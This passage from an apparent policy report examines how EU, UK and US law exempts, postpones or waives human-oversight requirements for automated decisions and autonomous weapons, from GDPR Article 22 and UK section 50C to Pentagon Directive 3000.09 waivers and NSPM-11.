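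Formally, this delays the proof of compliance but keeps the human-oversight requirements in place, since the regulator may authorise only a system that it believes meets them. In practice, officers could spend the first days of a crisis using a system whose stop button no one has tested. *Automating Authority*, a report by Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, calls it highly doubtful that anyone has built, or will build, AI so effective against sudden threats that it justifies bypassing normal procedures.

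Statewatch also documents how the European Clearing Board, an informal group set up by senior police officers, lobbied governments for some of the police exceptions during the negotiations. According to an internal document, this work led to "important changes in the Council position", including on remote biometrics and exceptions for law enforcement. People with an interest in claiming success wrote the document, so it may overstate their influence. Still, it shows police officers pressing for looser rules although they had no foreign competitor that would gain from slower reviews of matches. If anything, this counts against the competition hypothesis, or at least suggests that convenience can lead to looser rules just as rivalry can.

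### The postponement of the high-risk duties

The oversight duty in Article 14 does not apply to the army, and it does not yet apply to the police, because the EU has postponed it to December 2027 for systems such as face matching. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that moved the dates, attributes the postponement to late technical standards and guidance, the slow setup of national authorities, and the risk of significantly higher costs if the duties had begun on time. It leaves the military exclusion, Article 14 and Article 46 unchanged.

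The standards were indeed late. Suppliers that follow an official European standard are presumed to comply. The Commission asked the standards bodies to produce a set by April 2025, but they missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the bodies were still working on the rest. This matters especially for human oversight. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", so an oversight duty that began on time might have achieved little.

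Systems already on the market have longer to comply than the headline dates suggest. If a police force puts face-matching software into service in November 2027, a month before the deadline, it and its supplier have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A private bank that installs credit-scoring software that month may never have to comply, as long as the design does not change significantly. The supplier can keep selling identical copies after the deadline, because only the first sale of a given model counts. Statewatch notes that large EU databases for policing and migration are separately exempt until 2030.

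The omnibus also lets the Commission limit certain requirements, potentially including human oversight, for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, but only where those laws protect people at least as well. The Commission must specify by August 2027 where it will do so.

The formal grounds for the delay are lateness and cost, rather than competition. The omnibus mentions competitiveness in a separate passage about helping firms that must follow two sets of rules at once. Politicians were more direct about it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, recalls that talk of "protecting Europe's competitiveness" surrounded the law, though she considers the changes largely cosmetic and thinks Brussels mainly gave itself more time. Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its press release, *AI Act* (European Parliament, 2026), presented the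 measures as support for companies and the delay as a way to prevent legal uncertainty.

Most plausibly, missed deadlines created the problem and worries about Europe's economy made delay attractive. This fits poorly with the simple form of the competition hypothesis. Human review was supposed to be safe at banks and employers because a regulator can fine every firm that drops it, but that power was no help once legislators postponed the date on which fines could begin. Still, the EU has so far only delayed these duties for civilian users, while it never imposed them on armies and intelligence services.

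### Similar exclusions outside the EU

Governments secured a similar exception in the AI treaty adopted in 2024 by the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members. Countries that join need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, and it doesn't cover national defence at all. The treaty states that their other obligations continue. Vogiatzoglou finds the exception especially hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, the organisation's best-known treaty, doesn't exclude national security.

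That older convention gives the man in the face-matching example some protection. If an intelligence service misidentified him, he could complain that the state had violated his privacy or liberty, but he would have to prove the violation itself. Under the AI Act's rule for police, he would only have to show that a second officer never looked at the match.

An army would gain little from an exemption to rules that are not legally binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers rules on general-purpose AI in jurisdictions that have no developer of the most advanced models, including the EU, Kenya and Brazil. Only 22 per cent of the provisions it maps are in binding law.

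The AI Act, the Council of Europe's treaty and the American memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI all make an exception for national security. Supporters of the competition hypothesis could take this as a sign that states refuse to constrain themselves, but it could equally well be because drafters copy one another and treat defence as outside their responsibility. Telling these explanations apart would require checking whether countries with dangerous neighbours write broader exclusions than other countries.

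## When does data-protection law drop the right to a human decision?

Most of the AI Act's oversight duties have yet to take effect, but Article 22 of the GDPR has protected Europeans since 2018, whatever technology an organisation uses. It gives people the right to avoid decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them about as seriously (GDPR.eu, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). A refused loan or a cancelled benefit is serious enough to qualify, but a film recommendation is not.

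In 2023 the Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a human who only nominally makes the decision. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court held that a computer-generated credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even if a bank clerk formally refuses the loan. The Court also treated Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone complains.

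The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented to it, or EU or national law authorises it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. If a law authorises the decision, Article 22 requires only "suitable measures" to protect the person. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* says these "may include" human intervention. A recital recommends human intervention in every case, and a court might follow it. Still, a parliament could try to authorise fully automated tax penalties with some other safeguard, without having to mention security or an emergency.

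The omnibus law that postponed the AI Act's duties did not change Article 22. The European Commission proposed a companion bill that would rewrite the article to list when automated decisions are allowed, instead of stating a right to avoid them. The rewrite would also let companies rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. Governments were still discussing the companion bill in February 2026, when the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to delegations. By June the two bills had "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), and only the AI bill had a provisional deal. Article 22 therefore still had its original wording.

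### Where Article 22 stops

An intelligence service that uses software to put someone on a no-fly list doesn't have to follow Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 2(2) excludes activities outside the scope of EU law, and DSGVO-Portal's *GDPR Recital 16* gives national security as the example. National law may still protect the traveller.

The GDPR's exclusions are narrower than the AI Act's exclusion, which also covers private contractors. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that courts must interpret all the GDPR's exclusions strictly. The case concerned airlines that must send booking data to the authorities for use against terrorism and serious crime. The Court found that the GDPR still applies to the airlines when they collect and send the data, because they are not public authorities. This fits its earlier ruling in *La Quadrature du Net*.

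Some data is still under the GDPR, for example because a bank or a welfare office holds it. Article 23 allows a country to restrict people's rights over this data under Articles 12 to 22 by "a legislative measure", for reasons that include national security, defence and public security, according to *CHAPTER III Rights of the data subject*. The restriction must respect the essence of the right and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The measure must also specify, among other things, its purposes, the kinds of data and organisations it covers, and its safeguards against abuse. If a parliament wanted banks to freeze suspected terrorists' accounts without a human decision, it would have to set all this out, and a court could strike the law down.

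Police forces mostly follow Directive 2016/680 rather than the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive bans solely automated decisions that have adverse legal effects or significantly affect someone, unless a law authorises them and guarantees at least the right to obtain human intervention. This minimum is higher than the GDPR's for decisions authorised by law. Moving a decision from a welfare office to the police therefore doesn't remove the right to human review, at least on paper, but moving it to an intelligence service can, because the directive, like the GDPR, excludes national security.

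The Council of Europe's Convention 108+, a data-protection treaty adopted in 2018, also covers the security services. It gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing unless their views are considered. This is weaker than a right to a human decision, and states can make exceptions to it for national security and defence if the exceptions are set out in law, necessary and proportionate. EU data-protection law instead excludes national security from its scope.

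### National security in British law

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and then changed it. *Material scope*, the British version of Article 2, now covers activities that used to fall outside EU law, so national security is no longer entirely excluded. Parliament also deleted national security and defence from the grounds in Article 23 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* because the Data Protection Act 2018 deals with them separately.

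Section 26 of that Act lets any organisation set aside most data-protection rights, including those on automated decisions, where this "is required" to safeguard national security or for defence purposes. The organisation has to need the exemption for the data in question. If the Ministry of Defence used software to reject applicants for a cook's job, it would struggle to show that defence required denying them a human review.

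A minister can largely settle whether national security requires the exemption by signing a certificate under section 27, which counts as conclusive evidence that it does. The certificate can describe the data in general terms and cover data that nobody has collected yet. Only a cabinet minister or one of the government's senior law officers can sign one, and they cannot do so for defence purposes alone. Someone directly affected can appeal to a tribunal, which may quash the certificate if the minister had no reasonable grounds for it. The Information Commissioner publishes a record of certificates but can withhold their text for security reasons, so a rejected applicant may never find out that they could appeal.

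The intelligence services (MI5, MI6 and GCHQ) have their own rules in Part 4 of the Act, which Parliament modelled on Convention 108+. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave their sections on automated decisions the same core structure as the police rules, according to *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, a commentary by the law firm Kennedys. But for the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision might therefore not count as entirely automated if an analyst could have objected to a match but never opened the file. A police force in the same position would have to show meaningful human involvement. The services can set aside even these rules when national security requires it, again with a minister's certificate as conclusive evidence.

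### One police decision under the old and new rules

The 2025 Act loosened the rules for both businesses and the police. Businesses may now generally make solely automated decisions if they apply safeguards, whereas such decisions were previously banned with some exceptions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Both changes took effect on 5 February 2026.

Suppose a police force offers some first-time offenders a course instead of prosecution, and software decides who gets a place. The software rejects a man because his phone number appears in the files of an ongoing drugs investigation. He will face prosecution, so the decision is clearly significant.

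Under the old rules, in sections 49 and 50 of the 2018 Act, the force could leave this decision to software only if a law required or authorised it. The refusal could take effect before anyone looked at the man's case, but the force had to tell him in writing that the decision was automated. He then had a month to ask the force to reconsider or to take a new decision with a person involved, and the force had a month to respond.

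Under the new sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, the force now needs a law that authorises the decision only if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. A face match would normally count as sensitive. The force must tell the man about the decision, let him respond and contest it, and give him a human review if he wants one.

Section 50C lets the force drop all these safeguards if it needs to do so to avoid obstructing an official inquiry, avoid prejudicing the prevention or investigation of crime, protect public security, safeguard national security, or protect other people's rights. The force must then reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable", with meaningful human involvement.

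| | Before 5 February 2026 | New rules | New rules, with the section 50C exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a law authorise the automated decision? | Yes | Only if it uses sensitive data | Only if it uses sensitive data |
| Must the force tell the man that software decided? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can he demand a human review? | Yes, within a month | Yes | No |
| Must an officer review the decision if he doesn't ask? | No | No | Yes, but after the decision |

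The exemption could help a man who would never have asked for a review, since an officer must review his case anyway. But he can't tell the officer that the phone number used to belong to his brother. Section 50C sets no fixed deadline for the review and doesn't require the force to tell him the result. He could already have appeared in court and lost his job by the time an officer notices the mistake.

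*Data Use and Access Act 2025*, the government's summary of the changes, describes the reasons for using the exemption as "certain, limited". The crime reason alone could apply to a large share of police work, so the real limit is that the exemption must be "required". In the example, the force has a good reason for secrecy, because an explanation might alert the drug dealers. But secrecy doesn't explain why the review has to come later, since an officer could have read the file before the refusal without telling the man anything. A shortage of officers or time might explain the delay, but neither is among the five reasons.

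Kennedys note that the EU's GDPR has no equivalent to this later review. Article 11 of the police directive has no comparable exemption either, so Britain probably could not have adopted section 50C while it was an EU member state.

Under section 50D, ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, subject to Parliament's approval. A future government could decide that a quick look at the software's score is enough, and the Act would still appear to require human review.

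The 2025 Act also added a general national-security exemption for law-enforcement agencies, which covers the rights across this part of the Act. ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025* lists it among the changes. If national security required it, the force could rely on this exemption instead and would not have to give the man even a later review. According to ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), all the Act's data-protection provisions were in force by June 2026. None of these exemptions depends on an emergency or has an expiry date.

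### Hungary's suspension in 2020

Hungary suspended data-protection rights during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its government declared a "state of danger" in March 2020 and issued Decree 179/2020 on 4 May. The decree covered personal data that public bodies or companies used to fight the virus, including data used to coordinate state bodies' work. *Hungarian govt’s decision to limit GDPR rights is disproportionate and unjustified*, a letter by the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and two other organisations, includes a translation of the decree.

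The decree suspended all action on requests under Articles 15 to 22 of the GDPR until the state of danger ended, including requests people had already made. These articles include the rights to see, correct and erase one's data, and the Article 22 right to human review of automated decisions. Time limits for complaints to the regulator and for court proceedings would also start only after the emergency. Until then, people could not obtain a human review or quickly challenge the failure to provide one.

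The decree did not expressly allow organisations to automate more decisions. Since Article 22 is a ban, a hospital arguably still had to respect it. But a patient had to request human review of an automated decision, and the hospital could leave that request unanswered. Neither the three groups nor the European regulators cited anyone who had lost a human review this way, and the public argument was mostly about the other rights. Hungary is therefore evidence of how easily a government can suspend the right, but not that automated decisions harmed anyone.

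The three groups objected that the decree had no end date and did not explain why it was necessary. They also argued that Article 23 requires a "legislative measure", but the government had acted without parliament. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, first asked its Hungarian member for more information about the decree's scope, duration and necessity, according to Agence Europe's *EDPB closely reviewing Hungarian data protection measures*.

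The European Data Protection Board replied publicly on 2 June in its *Statement on restrictions on data subject rights* (2020). It accepted that protecting public health could justify some restrictions, but said that a pandemic alone was not enough. Each restriction had to contribute to public health and have a limited scope and duration. A suspension without a clear time limit would amount to a "de facto blanket suspension" and violate the essence of the rights. Such a measure is unlawful whatever its purpose, so there is no need to assess its proportionality. The Board did not adopt the groups' argument about parliament, and noted that the GDPR does not necessarily require a parliamentary act.

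The European Data Protection Board could not strike down the decree. In a letter to the groups, the Board (2020) stressed that its powers over such restrictions are limited, and in its statement it pointed out that the Commission has the duty to enforce EU law.

Hungary ended the state of danger on 18 June, a little over six weeks after issuing the decree. Parliament's Transitional Act lifted the suspension, according to Amnesty International Hungary's *Detailed analysis of the Transitional Act’s provisions on special legal order* (2020). The Board's criticism may have had little influence on this, because the government repealed close to 150 emergency decrees at the same time.

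Other emergency measures lasted longer. Public bodies could still take 45 or 90 days to answer some freedom-of-information requests. During the emergency, employers could average working hours over up to two years instead of the usual four months, and arrangements already made remained valid afterwards. The Transitional Act also let the government suspend acts of parliament by decree in any future state of danger, although these decrees would lapse after 15 days unless parliament extended them.

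### Human review of air-passenger matches

Two years later, the Court of Justice required human review in a case about terrorism. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human-rights group, had challenged a Belgian law based on the EU's Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive. Under the directive, airlines send booking details, such as names, itineraries and means of payment, to a national passenger information unit. The unit's software compares these details with databases of wanted people and with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals.

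In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that at least five out of every six passengers the software flagged were incorrect matches, according to European Commission figures that the Court of Justice of the European Union cited.

European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* points out that the EU's legislators had already required a person to review every match. The Court upheld the directive but made much of the system's justification depend on this review. Reviewers need clear and objective criteria, and the unit must document their work. The unit may pass a match to the police only if the review leaves a reasonable suspicion. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the police must prefer the reviewer's conclusion. The reviewer therefore acts before a match can reach the police, whereas an officer acting under Britain's section 50C gets involved after the decision.

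The Court also ruled out self-learning software that can change its own criteria without human review, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). It feared that nobody would be able to tell why such a system had flagged a passenger. The reviewer would then have nothing to check, and the passenger would have little chance of challenging the result in court.

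The Court required the authorities to make sure that people can understand how the criteria and programs work, so that they can decide whether to sue, but let them keep the criteria themselves secret during the administrative procedure. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, suggests that the Court also introduced a duty to notify people after a positive match, though the Court did not state this duty explicitly.

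Under the judgment, a country normally has to select which flights within the EU it will monitor, but it may monitor all of them if it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. A court or independent body must be able to review that decision, and the monitoring must last no longer than strictly necessary, although the country can extend it. This emergency exception lets the authorities collect more data, but they must still carry out the human review, even though the extra flights will produce more matches to check.

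The judgment protects passengers only where the PNR Directive or similar EU law applies. An intelligence service that analyses its own data for national security can still fall outside it.

### Emergencies other than war

The Hungarian government suspended data rights even though no foreign rival would have gained anything if hospitals had kept answering data requests in May 2020. A state can therefore set such a rule aside without facing a competitor. An overworked administration, or a government that dislikes scrutiny, may be reason enough. The competition hypothesis could still explain which rules return, since Hungary gave up little by restoring the data rights, while employers had a clear interest in keeping their longer averaging periods. But this is only one country and one emergency, and the government also kept powers with no obvious competitive value.

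The passenger-data case involved a much more dangerous threat, yet human review survived, partly because the police benefit from it. Without reviewers, they would have to pursue at least five mistaken matches for every correct one, so the private risk of automating, in the terms of the air-defence example, was high. There was also usually time for a check, since an officer can look at a match while the passenger is still in the air. If better software reduced the errors to one in a hundred, the police would have much less reason to want reviewers, and the rule would depend more on the Court.

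But a court challenge can take much longer than an emergency suspension lasts. The Belgian group filed its case in July 2017, and the Court of Justice ruled in June 2022, almost five years later. The Hungarian suspension ended after about six weeks. A government that suspends human review for a short emergency will probably have restored it, or replaced it with something permanent, before any judge decides whether the suspension was lawful.

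## How does the United States military waive its own human-judgment rules?

The main American rule on human involvement in weapons is a directive that the Defense Department wrote for itself in 2012 and can change without a vote in Congress. The current version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), covers autonomous weapon systems and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The people in charge of either kind must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the weapon uses force.

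The directive lets the department waive the review in which senior officials check a new autonomous weapon before the military develops it and again before troops use it. The waiver does not cover the human-judgment standard. But the standard is vague, and the review is the main occasion when senior officials have to decide whether a particular weapon meets it.

### What the standard requires

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". It doesn't require a person in the loop, since it sets out how autonomous weapon systems can be approved. It doesn't always require a person on the loop either, because operator-supervised weapons, which someone can override, are only one type of autonomous weapon it allows. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that handles requests for review, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system",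 according to Breaking Defense.

People can therefore exercise all the required judgment before the weapon is launched. Suppose the army wants a drone to search a valley and destroy any tank of a certain enemy model. A commander studies the valley, decides the risk to civilians is acceptable, sets a boundary and a time limit, and sends the drone. Nobody approves the individual strikes. The directive requires the drone to finish within the area and time the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for more input. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. But the directive doesn't require a constant radio link, so the off switch may not work while the enemy is jamming the signal.

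Whether this commander is in the loop depends on how one defines the process, as with the driver using cruise control in DiNapoli's example. The commander has to approve the mission but has no part in choosing each tank. A rule requiring a person to approve each strike would prohibit the drone, but the Pentagon's standard probably allows it.

### Which weapons need senior approval?

Whether a drone needs senior review can depend on how its operator describes the target. If the operator selects four particular tanks parked at a bridge, they are a "specific target group" under the directive, so the drone is considered semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If the operator instead sends the drone to a valley to destroy any tank of a certain model, it does need the review, because a model of tank is not a specific target group. This is true even if the drone ends up destroying the same four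 tanks.

The directive also exempts some fully autonomous weapons. The table applies its categories to a few examples.

| Weapon and use | How the directive treats it | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone sent against tanks that an operator has picked out | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone that looks for any tank of a given model | Autonomous | Yes |
| Ship's gun that shoots down a salvo of missiles while a sailor can stop it | Operator-supervised defence of a crewed vessel against objects | No |
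| The same gun, set to select and fire at people | Autonomous, outside the exemption for defence against objects | Yes |
| Gun that protects an uncrewed boat on deployment from drones, with an operator who can stop it | Operator-supervised defence of an uncrewed vessel against objects | No |
| Device that selects enemy drones and jams them | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects | No |
| Software that attacks a computer network | Outside the directive | No |

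Exempt weapons must still meet the human-judgment standard and pass the military's ordinary approval process. Officials have to record why a weapon is exempt, once before development and again before it is put into operational use. Commanders may not modify an exempt weapon or use it outside the exemption without the senior approval from which it was exempt. The directive doesn't apply at all to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. That last category arguably includes software that draws up lists of targets at a headquarters far from any launcher.

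The exemption for ships and bases covers "time-critical or saturation attacks", in which waiting for an officer to approve each shot could be fatal. This fits the competition hypothesis, which predicts that the department will require less scrutiny where delay is most dangerous. But the exemption also requires an operator who can intervene, and it applies only when the targets are objects. A gun that fires at incoming missiles is less likely to kill a bystander than one that fires at people, so the low risk to bystanders may explain the exemption equally well.

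### What do the reviewers have to check?

Three officials must approve the valley drone before formal development: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking officer in the armed forces. Before troops can use it, three officials must approve it again, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

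At the first stage, the reviewers look mainly at designs and plans. They must verify that commanders will be able to exercise the required judgment, that the drone will stay within its limits, and that it accounts for the risk to everyone else in the valley when choosing targets. They also need a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. By the second stage, the army must have demonstrated these things under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to fool the drone. It must also have shown that engineers can quickly reprogram the drone if it acts in unintended ways, and trained operators must find its controls easy to understand.

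Approval covers only the version that the officials reviewed. The drone needs a new review if a change to its algorithms, targets or operating environment is substantial enough to fall outside the earlier approval. This is a sensible precaution, since a system that recognises tanks in a desert may fail in a forest. But it could be a serious burden in a war where both sides rewrite their drones' software every few weeks.

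### Has any weapon needed the review?

In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, the Pentagon said that no weapon had needed the senior review. The armed services may have been cautious and not asked for weapons that search for their own targets. The exemptions may also have been wide enough to cover everything the services wanted, or designers may have kept a step in which an operator selects the target, partly to avoid the review.

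Another possibility is that officers with promising weapons chose different projects because they didn't know how to get a review. The old directive required one without explaining the process, according to Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. He told Breaking Defense that it wasn't clear "what to do, who do I talk to". The 2023 revision created a working group to advise the services on whether a weapon needs approval and what problems the reviewers may raise.

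If confusion had been the main obstacle, the number of reviews should have risen after 2023. The public can't check whether it did. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, and officials were still "tight-lipped" more than a year later, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Congress has since required an annual report to its defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, with the first due by the end of 2025, so legislators may know whether reviews increased.

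### What does an urgent waiver drop?

Suppose war breaks out while the army is still testing the valley drone. Any of the four officials involved in the reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for a waiver on grounds of "urgent military need". If the Deputy Secretary agrees, the army no longer needs the three signatures, and nobody has to go through the reviewers' checklist.

The rest of the directive continues to apply. The drone must still allow appropriate levels of human judgment, and the army must still test it, train its operators and obtain a legal review. Commanders remain bound by the law of war. The waiver removes only a check on compliance, but without that check the army would judge for itself whether its drone met a standard that nobody has defined, at a time when it badly wanted the drone.

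The directive doesn't explain what counts as an urgent military need. It sets no time limit on a waiver and doesn't require the officials to carry out the missed review later, so a weapon could stay in service for years without one. By contrast, British police who use section 50C to skip the safeguards on an automated decision must reconsider that decision afterwards.

The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of each waiver, giving the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. The duty also applies to waivers under any directive that replaces the current one. But if a new directive abolished the senior review, there would be no waivers to report.

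Congress can receive the notice after the weapon has been in combat for four weeks. The notice does not let Congress block the waiver, though a committee could call officials to a hearing or cut the weapon's funding in the next budget.

*Limitations on use of artificial intelligence by Department of Defense*, an amendment proposed in the House and drafted by Representative Barrett of Michigan, would create a much stronger waiver. It would prohibit autonomous weapons from using AI in offensive lethal force "without appropriate levels of human judgment". The Secretary could waive this prohibition after finding an imminent threat to national security, and would have five days to give notice. The amendment would write the Pentagon's standard into law but let the Secretary suspend it, which the directive's waiver does not allow.

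### The order to rewrite the directive

The Pentagon could weaken the standard for every weapon at once by rewriting the directive. The *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023) requires the Secretary only to brief the congressional defence committees on the nature and purpose of any change.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required him to review it every year after that. The department does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest public one.

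NSPM-11 also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25 and "associated guidance". President Biden had signed the memorandum in October 2024. An accompanying framework listed prohibited uses of AI, including removing the human from presidential decisions on nuclear weapons, and allowed waivers. The "associated guidance" probably includes this framework.

In its place, NSPM-11 calls for a new policy on AI in national security systems, which is supposed to stay close to the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. Those rules, in *Memo 25-21*, include the waiver for safeguards that seriously impede critical operations. If the new policy copies them, military and intelligence agencies could get a similar waiver, and their operations are far more likely to be urgent than those of civilian agencies.

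The order gives only a few clues about what the new weapons directive should contain. AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and must respect the chain of command, but the memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". For the valley drone, this could mean that an operator must watch it and be able to stop it, which is more than the current directive requires. It could also mean that someone examines the wreckage the next day and corrects the software. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the order could signal a major change in policy, but its wording allows either a looser or a tighter rule.

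The memorandum explicitly gives competition as a reason for moving faster, which is the motive the competition hypothesis proposes. It says that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors deployed autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

But the Executive Office of the President's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), issued under Biden, gave the same warning, that without responsible speed the United States "risks losing ground to strategic competitors". Biden nevertheless paired the memorandum with a list of prohibited uses. The two presidents described much the same danger less than twenty months apart but reached different conclusions about safeguards. Advances by rival militaries in the meantime may explain the difference, but the change of president is at least as plausible an explanation.

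### The Senate committee's draft

Five days after Trump signed NSPM-11, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would make the human-judgment standard law and specify some of its requirements. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), weapons would have to allow for human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to give their controllers enough data to monitor them and record the data and logic behind each choice of target.

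The valley drone could still be legal under this draft, since a weapon can allow for supervision without anyone supervising it. But its designers would have to give an operator a way to stop it. If it destroyed a farmer's tractor, investigators could look up why it had mistaken the tractor for a tank. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses, so that the same mistake would be easier to spot in another unit's drone.

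The draft would also put the senior review into law. The department can now abolish the review by issuing a new directive and briefing Congress. If the review were in a statute, the department could avoid it only if Congress repealed the requirement or the statute allowed a waiver. This would be the largest change for the rule's future, although it wouldn't by itself make the reviewers stricter.

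Testing is a weaker point. The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to make sure the weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

The provisions came mostly from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The committee also included large parts of a proposal by another Democrat, Mark Kelly, whose *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026) was a separate bill to set requirements for human judgment in autonomous weapons. In the same draft, the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, so it evidently saw no conflict between having more of these weapons and having more control over them. The draft also contains a ban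 on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

Senators from both parties on the committee backed tighter rules while the military was using AI heavily in a war with Iran, as Small Wars Journal (2026) noted. This is evidence against a simple version of the competition hypothesis, in which competition makes such rules politically impossible. Still, senators risk little by supporting a draft, and the rules would affect commanders only if the draft became law.

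The provisions on autonomous weapons had not become law by early December 2026. As of mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate had only a committee version, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The two chambers must agree on a single text, and either could give up these provisions in exchange for something else.

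### The case for speed

The Pentagon mainly complains that it buys weapons too slowly to keep up with cheap drones. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for its counter-drone task force as saying it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". An enemy can replace a drone's software overnight, whereas two rounds of senior approval may take much longer. If the delay leaves soldiers without a defence, people can die because of the review.

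On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters under a four-star officer for the drone programmes now spread across the armed services. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the command is meant to address an acquisition system that can't keep pace with technology. An internal memo of 30 November sets targets of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating and 7 January for the Pentagon to send the president its choice of commander. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the memo's description of the mission, which is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities".

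A new unified command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, its draft bill would permit a similar command for robotic and autonomous systems. But the officials running the project wrote that if Congress does not pass legislation, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". They evidently intend to do as much as they can without legislation.

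The command would not change the human-judgment rule, because the directive applies to every part of the department. Many of the drones it buys may be remotely piloted or attack only targets an operator selects, so they would need no senior review. The command could still weaken the rule in practice, because a headquarters that the Pentagon judges by how many drones it delivers, and how quickly, will have a strong reason to request waivers or choose designs that fit the exemptions.

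Much of the case for speed, however, has little to do with removing people from decisions. The military could shorten its contracts, buy from more suppliers and hire more reviewers while still requiring a person to approve each strike. The need for speed conflicts directly with human approval only during an engagement, and the directive already exempts supervised weapons that defend against the most urgent attacks, those on ships and bases.

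### The critics and the problem of definitions

Some critics object to the direction of policy more than to any particular clause. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, said NSPM-11 paid "lip service" to constitutional rights. Similar complaints predate Trump's order. When the Biden administration revised the directive, Klare (2023) wrote in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* that the new version seemed designed to bring more autonomous weapons into the arsenal. Scharre's praise for its clearer procedures is compatible with this view, since more weapons can pass a review when officers know how to request one.

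Others worry about who answers for mistakes. The scholar Zaza Tsotniashvili told Small Wars Journal that the United States could be legally and ethically exposed if autonomous weapons killed civilians "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain". NSPM-11 holds commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, point out that this places accountability within the chain of command rather than with external regulators. Superiors can hold a commander accountable for a drone strike only if they learn what went wrong and want to act on it. The Senate draft's records and incident register would help them learn what went wrong, but wouldn't make them want to act.

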